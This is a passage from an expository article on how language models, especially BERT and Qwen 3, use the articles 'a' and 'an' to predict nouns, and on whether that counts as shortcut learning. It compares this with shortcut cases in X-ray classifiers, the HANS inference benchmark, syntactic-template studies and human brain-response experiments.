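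The *an* neuron's output has a large dot product with the stored vector for *an*, so it raises that word's score directly. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), many neurons in GPT-2's late layers similarly raise or lower the scores of a related set of tokens directly, such as second-person pronouns. But the *an* neuron handles only the last step, so it doesn't explain how the model gets from a mention of an apple tree to a noun that needs *an*.

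In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the earlier steps in Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their prompts describe a person or thing, as in "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is *an accountant*. They split the models' internal activity into features that each tend to be active for one concept.

In the 14B model, features for accountants were active before the model wrote the article, and they activated other features that promote *an*. Switching off the features for the noun made *an* less likely when it was the right article, but had almost no effect when the right article was *a*. A model that writes *a* by default needs to predict the noun in advance mainly when the noun takes *an*.

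The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote *a*. The 14B model got more than 80 percent of the *an* cases right. This seems to conflict with Kim and Lee, who report planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, also report planning in models from that size up. They added a vector at the question mark to steer the answer from one noun to another, for pairs such as *eye* and *heart*, and this also affected the words leading up to the answer.

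The experiments measure different things, though. Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model already chose the right article, and Maar and colleagues artificially strengthened the model's forecast of the noun. A small model could have the link from noun to article but forecast the noun too weakly to overcome its preference for *a*. The results for the 4B and 8B models support this. They often failed to predict *an*, but the right article became much more likely when Hanna and Ameisen made the features for the noun five times as active.

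Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to improve at choosing between *a* and *an*. The training text always supplies the correct article, so a model that predicted *a* before *accountant* never continues from its own mistake.

When a model generates text, the mistake also affects the noun. In the invented price example, *upsurge* has a probability of 0.12 before the model chooses an article, but only 0.002 once it has written *a*. A left-to-right model that overuses *a* will therefore underuse nouns that start with a vowel sound. GPT-2 Large ranked *an* first only 1,500 times in a text sample that contained it 12,000 times. Even a good predictor would show some of that gap, since *an* is often a possible next word without being the most likely one.

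Hanna and Ameisen also supplied the article themselves and let the models continue. Models above 4 billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80 percent of the time after the correct article, but even the best models did so only 30 to 40 percent of the time after the wrong one. Some of these misses may be harmless, because a continuation such as "a certified accountant" would count as a miss. But the drop is large and suggests that an article already in the text can outweigh meaning in left-to-right models too.

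Hanna and Ameisen found weaker results in Spanish. No model got more than about 60 percent of the *la* cases right, and few features for the upcoming noun were active. They suggest that Qwen 3 may simply be less capable in Spanish.

### What carries over to masked models

The forecasting experiment says little about how BERT predicts a noun after *an*, because the article is already in the text.

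The direction in the word vectors is more likely to carry over to BERT. As the clusters of idioms showed, *an* can change BERT's predictions only by shifting the vector at the gap in a way that separates vowel-initial from consonant-initial words. The training step for output vectors is also the same, except that h depends on the text on both sides of the gap. The many vowel-initial neighbours of *interest* in BERT's last layer are weak evidence that the direction carries over. But Kim and Lee tested no masked models, so it is unknown whether one direction is enough in BERT.

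A researcher could find out by training the same classifier on BERT's stored vectors and testing it on words like *hour* and *university*. If it works, the direction d could also help correct the article's effect on predictions. After *an*, the researcher could set the gap vector's component along d to its average value after words such as *my*, which go with any noun. *Hike* and *boost* should then move up the list for *increase*. Unlike averaging the predictions for *a* and *an*, this would not require an estimate of how likely each article is. Setting the component to zero would be riskier, because zero may not be its normal value in a neutral context.

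Existing work on articles in masked models covers when to use an indefinite article, not whether it should be *a* or *an*. In *Abstraction not Memory*, Tayyar Madabushi, Divjak and Milin (2022) trained BERT to choose between *the*, *a/an* and no article, counting *a* and *an* as the same answer. For *a/an*, BERT's choices had a correlation of 0.66 with the original text, compared with 0.59 for the combined choices of four people.

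### Filling the article and the noun together

Masked diffusion models write whole texts by starting with a row of mask symbols and replacing some of them at each step, often many at once. According to *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs* (2025), such a model can have the right probabilities for every mask and still choose words that don't agree with each other when it replaces several masks at once.

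The invented price example shows how. *An* has a probability of 0.206, and the two vowel-initial nouns have a combined probability of 0.20. If a model draws the article and the noun independently, the probability that they clash is

0.206 × 0.80 + 0.794 × 0.20 = 0.32

If it fills one first and then takes it into account when filling the other, the probability of a clash is only 0.01.

Taking the most likely word for each gap would avoid the clash here, since it gives "a rise", but it can fail with other probabilities. If *upsurge* had a probability of 0.30, *rise* and *boost* had 0.25 each, and *hike* had 0.20, the most likely article would be *a* and the most likely noun would be *upsurge*, which gives "a upsurge".

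Neither that paper nor *DSL-LLaDA* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted article errors, but Yu and colleagues measured repetition, which they also attribute to filling gaps independently. They tested versions of LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 prompts with room for 256 tokens per answer. When the model ran 16 or fewer times per answer, the versions that prevent early endings repeated the same word in more than 60 percent of adjacent word pairs.

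Their version, which doesn't make any word final until the last step, stayed below 10 percent. With 128 runs, the best ordinary version repeated itself slightly less than theirs. Checking every *a* and *an* in the same answers against a pronouncing dictionary would show whether article errors also become rarer with more runs.

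## Whether this is a fault, and how it compares with shortcuts in other systems

The link between *an* and vowel sounds helps a language model write correct English, but it also lowers *hike*'s rank among replacements for *increase*. Researchers often call this kind of rule a shortcut, meaning one that scores well on training or test data but is not the rule users want. The label fits only partly here, because *an* is good evidence about the next word.

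### Where the idea comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for many failures that researchers had studied separately. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it could only guess when the shapes appeared in other corners, because it had learned position instead of shape.

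A shortcut in this sense works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differs systematically. Most benchmarks take their test and training examples from the same source, so they can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues add that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The training pictures alone give no reason to prefer shape over position.

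One of their real examples is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It measured the chance that a network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new scans from them, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

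About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of the NIH scans, so the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai. A network could tell where a scan came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without looking at the images, gives a score of 0.861.

To test whether this difference mattered, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the network did about as well on data from Indiana as on its own test data. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common in one source, the network scored higher on its own test data but not on the Indiana data.

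The best-known language example concerns inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examines MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for this task. In 2,419 of the training pairs, the first sentence contains every word of the second. The second sentence follows from the first in 2,158 of these, or 89 percent, so a model can do well on these pairs by assuming that it always follows.

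McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS, in which this assumption is right half the time. It fails, for example, because "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

| How the second sentence relates to the first | When it follows | When it does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only words from it | 95% | 16% |
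| Repeats a run of consecutive words | 99% | 4% |
| Repeats a complete grammatical unit | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI itself. Crowd workers found HANS difficult too, but their accuracy was about the same whether the second sentence followed from the first (75 percent) or not (77 percent). Their mistakes therefore don't suggest that they relied on shared words.

Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to about 100 percent on every part of HANS. But when McCoy and colleagues left out the passive examples in which the second sentence follows from the first, BERT got all examples of that kind wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut, that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

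*UNMASK* (2026) reports that, with ordinary training, BERT scores 84.6 percent on MNLI but 9.5 percent on the HANS pairs where shared words are misleading. The paper's method for finding and countering shortcuts raises the HANS score to 54.3 percent on average, though results vary widely between training runs.

### Sentence form in newer models

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies whether the grammatical pattern of a prompt can override its meaning. In its main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with a similar pattern.

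Researchers trained OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 sentences that link pairs of names, such as Paris and France. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. They then changed the words, the pattern or both. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Wording | Pattern for this type of fact | Pattern for another type of fact |
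|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites hardly affects the answers, but using the pattern for another type of fact cuts accuracy by more than half compared with the original wording. Random words usually prevent the model from answering correctly, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical.

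The prompts were also deliberately vague. One describes a place only as having "a fundamental association with" the missing answer, without mentioning countries. The pattern was one of the few clues to which fact the sentence was about, so it was reasonable for the model to use it. The experiment shows that models can learn to depend on grammatical patterns, but not that they rely on them over a clearly stated meaning.

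Shaib and colleagues also tested models without training them on the artificial sentences. In one task, the models judged whether a message was positive or negative. On prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo 2's accuracy was 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36. But the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording. A model that gets one prompt wrong will often get a close rewording wrong too, so this definition would produce some drop even if grammar had no effect.

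They call the GPT-4o results speculative because they could not confirm that its training included these prompts, and they did not test reasoning models.

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in commercial models from late 2025. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 responded to a list of sentences such as "If it's sunny, go for a walk" with Python code. Murray and colleagues attribute such errors to how developers combine separate data sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the examples for one behaviour share a style of phrasing, the model can learn to respond to that style.

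Researchers used an automated search to find prompts that cause such errors. In the search for cases where a model wrongly contradicts the user, 52 percent of the final 75 prompts caused the error in Haiku 4.5, 23 percent in GPT-5.1 and 9 percent in Claude Opus 4.5. The rates in ordinary use would be much lower, since the search kept the most successful prompts. But the errors were not flukes, because rewording the prompts reduced the failure rate only slightly across the behaviours studied.

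Shared words can also mislead methods that compare vectors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three sentences: an original *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a sentence *x* that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passes if

distance(a, p) < min(distance(a, x), distance(p, x))

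A model should place "a black cat on a white chair" closer to "a white chair with a black cat on it" than to "a white cat on a black chair". Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made errors at every layer, though fewer in the later ones. Models trained to compare sentences were nearly perfect when only a name changed, but did poorly when the change affected a colour or who did what to whom.

Other recent work suggests the opposite. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained models on languages with artificially disrupted grammar, and found that models with billions of parameters were less sensitive to the disruption than small ones such as GPT-2 and relied more on meaning. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people readily generalised from the grammatical form of an invented verb even when they attached no meaning to it, while language models depended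 more on meaning.

The influence of form therefore varies with the model and the task. Larger models might be less affected by articles than BERT, but neither study tested this. Hanna and Ameisen's results suggest that the effect persists, since even their best models usually failed to produce the expected noun after the wrong article.

### Is it a mistake to follow the article?

Relying on the article is arguably a shortcut. The article is a single word next to the gap, and using it lowers the training loss whenever a noun follows *a* or *an*. The article can also outweigh the meaning a user cares about. When BERT could not see the target word, its suggestions fitted *an* more than three times as often as the gold substitutes did.

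But the article does not replace meaning the way shared words can replace an understanding of who paid whom, because thousands of English words start with a vowel sound and a model that used only the article would still predict nouns badly. Training rewards the model for using the article together with the rest of the sentence. For *accord*, BERT suggested *understanding*, *agreement* and *arrangement*, which all fit *an* and are also related in meaning.

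The article is also a reliable cue in new data. *An* comes before vowel sounds in novels, contracts and news reports, whereas the link between Mount Sinai and pneumonia doesn't help diagnose patients in Indiana. Following the article to fill gaps therefore doesn't fail in the way that Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut requires.

Even a perfect masked language model would use the article to predict a missing word. No amount of knowledge about prices can show whether a writer chose *rise* or *upsurge*, but *an* before the gap favors *upsurge*. Counting shared words, by contrast, would be unnecessary for a model that judged inference perfectly, because it could work out what follows from the sentence itself.

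On this view, the mistake lies in using the probabilities to rank synonyms, which BERT never learned to do.

Whether an article's influence on BERT is a defect depends on how the model is used. Hardly anyone wants a model just to fill gaps. Devlin and colleagues hid words to train BERT for other language tasks, so one could judge it by how well its vectors represent meaning. By that standard, it is a defect if a word's vector depends on the article beside it. But other uses need grammatical information. For example, a program that corrects "an hike" would work worse if its vectors contained no trace of the article.

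The argument against calling BERT's behaviour a fault is stronger. The fault is in a substitution system that treats BERT's probabilities as a measure of meaning, and the system's developers can fix that without changing BERT. The term "shortcut" also describes such a system better than it describes BERT.

Image recognition networks can also give a genuine clue too much weight. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard network classified the image as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9 percent. Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant in ordinary photographs, just as *an* is good evidence in ordinary text that the next word begins with a vowel sound.

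*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the texture result, arguing that the added texture brings colours and pieces of outline with it and often covers more of the picture than the shape does. The test may therefore exaggerate how much networks prefer texture. Tests with articles need similar care, because a sentence containing "an hike" differs from normal text in more than the meaning of one word.

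### How readers respond to articles

People use articles too, but it is less clear whether they predict the sound of the next word. The most famous evidence comes from a 2005 experiment in which DeLong, Urbach and Kutas showed 32 people sentences one word at a time and measured the N400, a brain response that is weaker for expected words. One sentence began "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly". In a separate test, 86 percent of people continued it with *a*, and 89 percent wrote *kite* after *a*.

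Some readers in the main experiment saw *an airplane* instead of *a kite*. If they had already predicted the first sound of *kite*, *an* should have been unexpected before *airplane* appeared. DeLong and colleagues found that the N400 was weaker for more expected articles as well as more expected nouns. Since *a* and *an* mean the same, they concluded that readers predict how upcoming words sound.

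*Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension* (Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 334 people in nine laboratories. The table shows how much weaker the N400 was for a completely expected word than for a completely unexpected one.

| | Change in microvolts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 2.22 | 1.76 to 2.69 |
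| Article | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.67 |

The result for nouns replicated, but the result for articles did not. Nieuwland and colleagues put the original article effect at about 1.25 microvolts, more than four times their own estimate. They also note that the original analysis reduced 2,560 measurements to ten averages, which left a lot of uncertainty. At one electrode, the correlation was 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.92.

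In a second test, Nieuwland and colleagues showed the readers phrases such as "a apple" and "an apple". The wrong article changed the brain's response to the noun in all nine laboratories, so the readers had registered the difference between *a* and *an*.

A small effect at the article may still exist. *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability* describes objections to the replication's methods and analysis, some from researchers who reanalysed the data. One reanalysis used the logarithm of each word's expected probability and found a small but statistically significant effect of the article. Nieuwland and colleagues reply that complex brain recordings allow many analyses, and that this result is not far from their own conclusion.

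Readers may also have little reason to react to *an*, since the boy could still fly "an old kite". In two large collections of English text, a noun directly follows *a* or *an* only about 33 percent of the time. BERT also has the text after the gap. In "with an ___ in the conversion price", that text shows that the missing word must be the noun itself, so *an* is stronger evidence for BERT than for a reader who has only reached the article.

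A gendered article is also more informative for human readers. Spanish *el* normally rules out a feminine noun even if an adjective comes first. Nieuwland and colleagues cite studies in Spanish and Dutch that found brain responses to articles of an unexpected gender, although the type of response varied and the effects appeared only when the noun was highly predictable. Similarly, in the substitution experiments, gender had a stronger effect in Italian than sound had in English.

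These experiments measure what readers expect, not what they think words mean. Someone who notices the error in "an hike" can still recognise that *hike* means much the same as *increase*. Swords relied on this ability when it told annotators to ignore grammar. BERT can't be given that instruction when it predicts the word in a gap, so the developer of a substitution system has to remove the article's influence some other way.

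### Three problems that share a name

The word "shortcut" can refer to three problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A coincidental cue stops working on new data | The hospital as a sign of pneumonia | Train on more varied data and test in new places |
| A system uses a valid cue for the wrong purpose | *An* as a reason to reject *hike* as a synonym | Change how the system uses the predictions |
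| A test score hides either problem | "A bumblebee is an ___" as a test of knowledge | Remove the cue from the test or report separate scores |

The article's effect on substitution comes from using a valid cue for the wrong purpose. More training text would not remove the effect, because the new text would follow the same rule. Training BERT on text with randomly chosen articles might remove it, but the model would be worse at predicting real English.

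The article can also inflate a test score, as in the question about bumblebees, where *insect* was the only category that fitted *an*.

A cue in a test does not prove that a model needs it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from inference tests and measured how much of each model's performance remained:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (original score − chance)

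They compared MNLI with ANLI, whose annotators wrote sentences specifically to fool strong models. The table shows R for some of the models.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 |

OLMo 3 keeps 70 percent of its above-chance performance on MNLI even though many of the questions no longer make sense to a person. One possible reason is that its training data included the test. Another is that the remaining words are enough to predict the answer, since the annotators who wrote MNLI often used words like *not* in contradictions.

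To separate these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote new questions from recent Wikipedia text, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 without its best-known cues. When the nouns were removed from the questions, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style set (50 to 75 percent) than on the other set (37 to 57 percent). Memorisation cannot explain this, because the questions were new.

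When only nouns and verbs remained, without words such as *not*, the pattern reversed in all seven models tested this way. They kept 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style questions and 62 to 74 percent on the others.

With the sentences intact, however, the models correctly answered 93 to 98 percent of the questions that lacked the usual cues. They could therefore do the task without those cues, and their high MNLI scores did not show which method they were using.

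Average scores can hide the article's effect in a different way. Few Swords targets directly follow *a* or *an*, so reranking could raise both accuracy and article agreement. A separate score for these nouns would show the problem, as separate scores for each hospital did for the X-rays. The network that scored 0.931 on the combined scans scored 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from the NIH.
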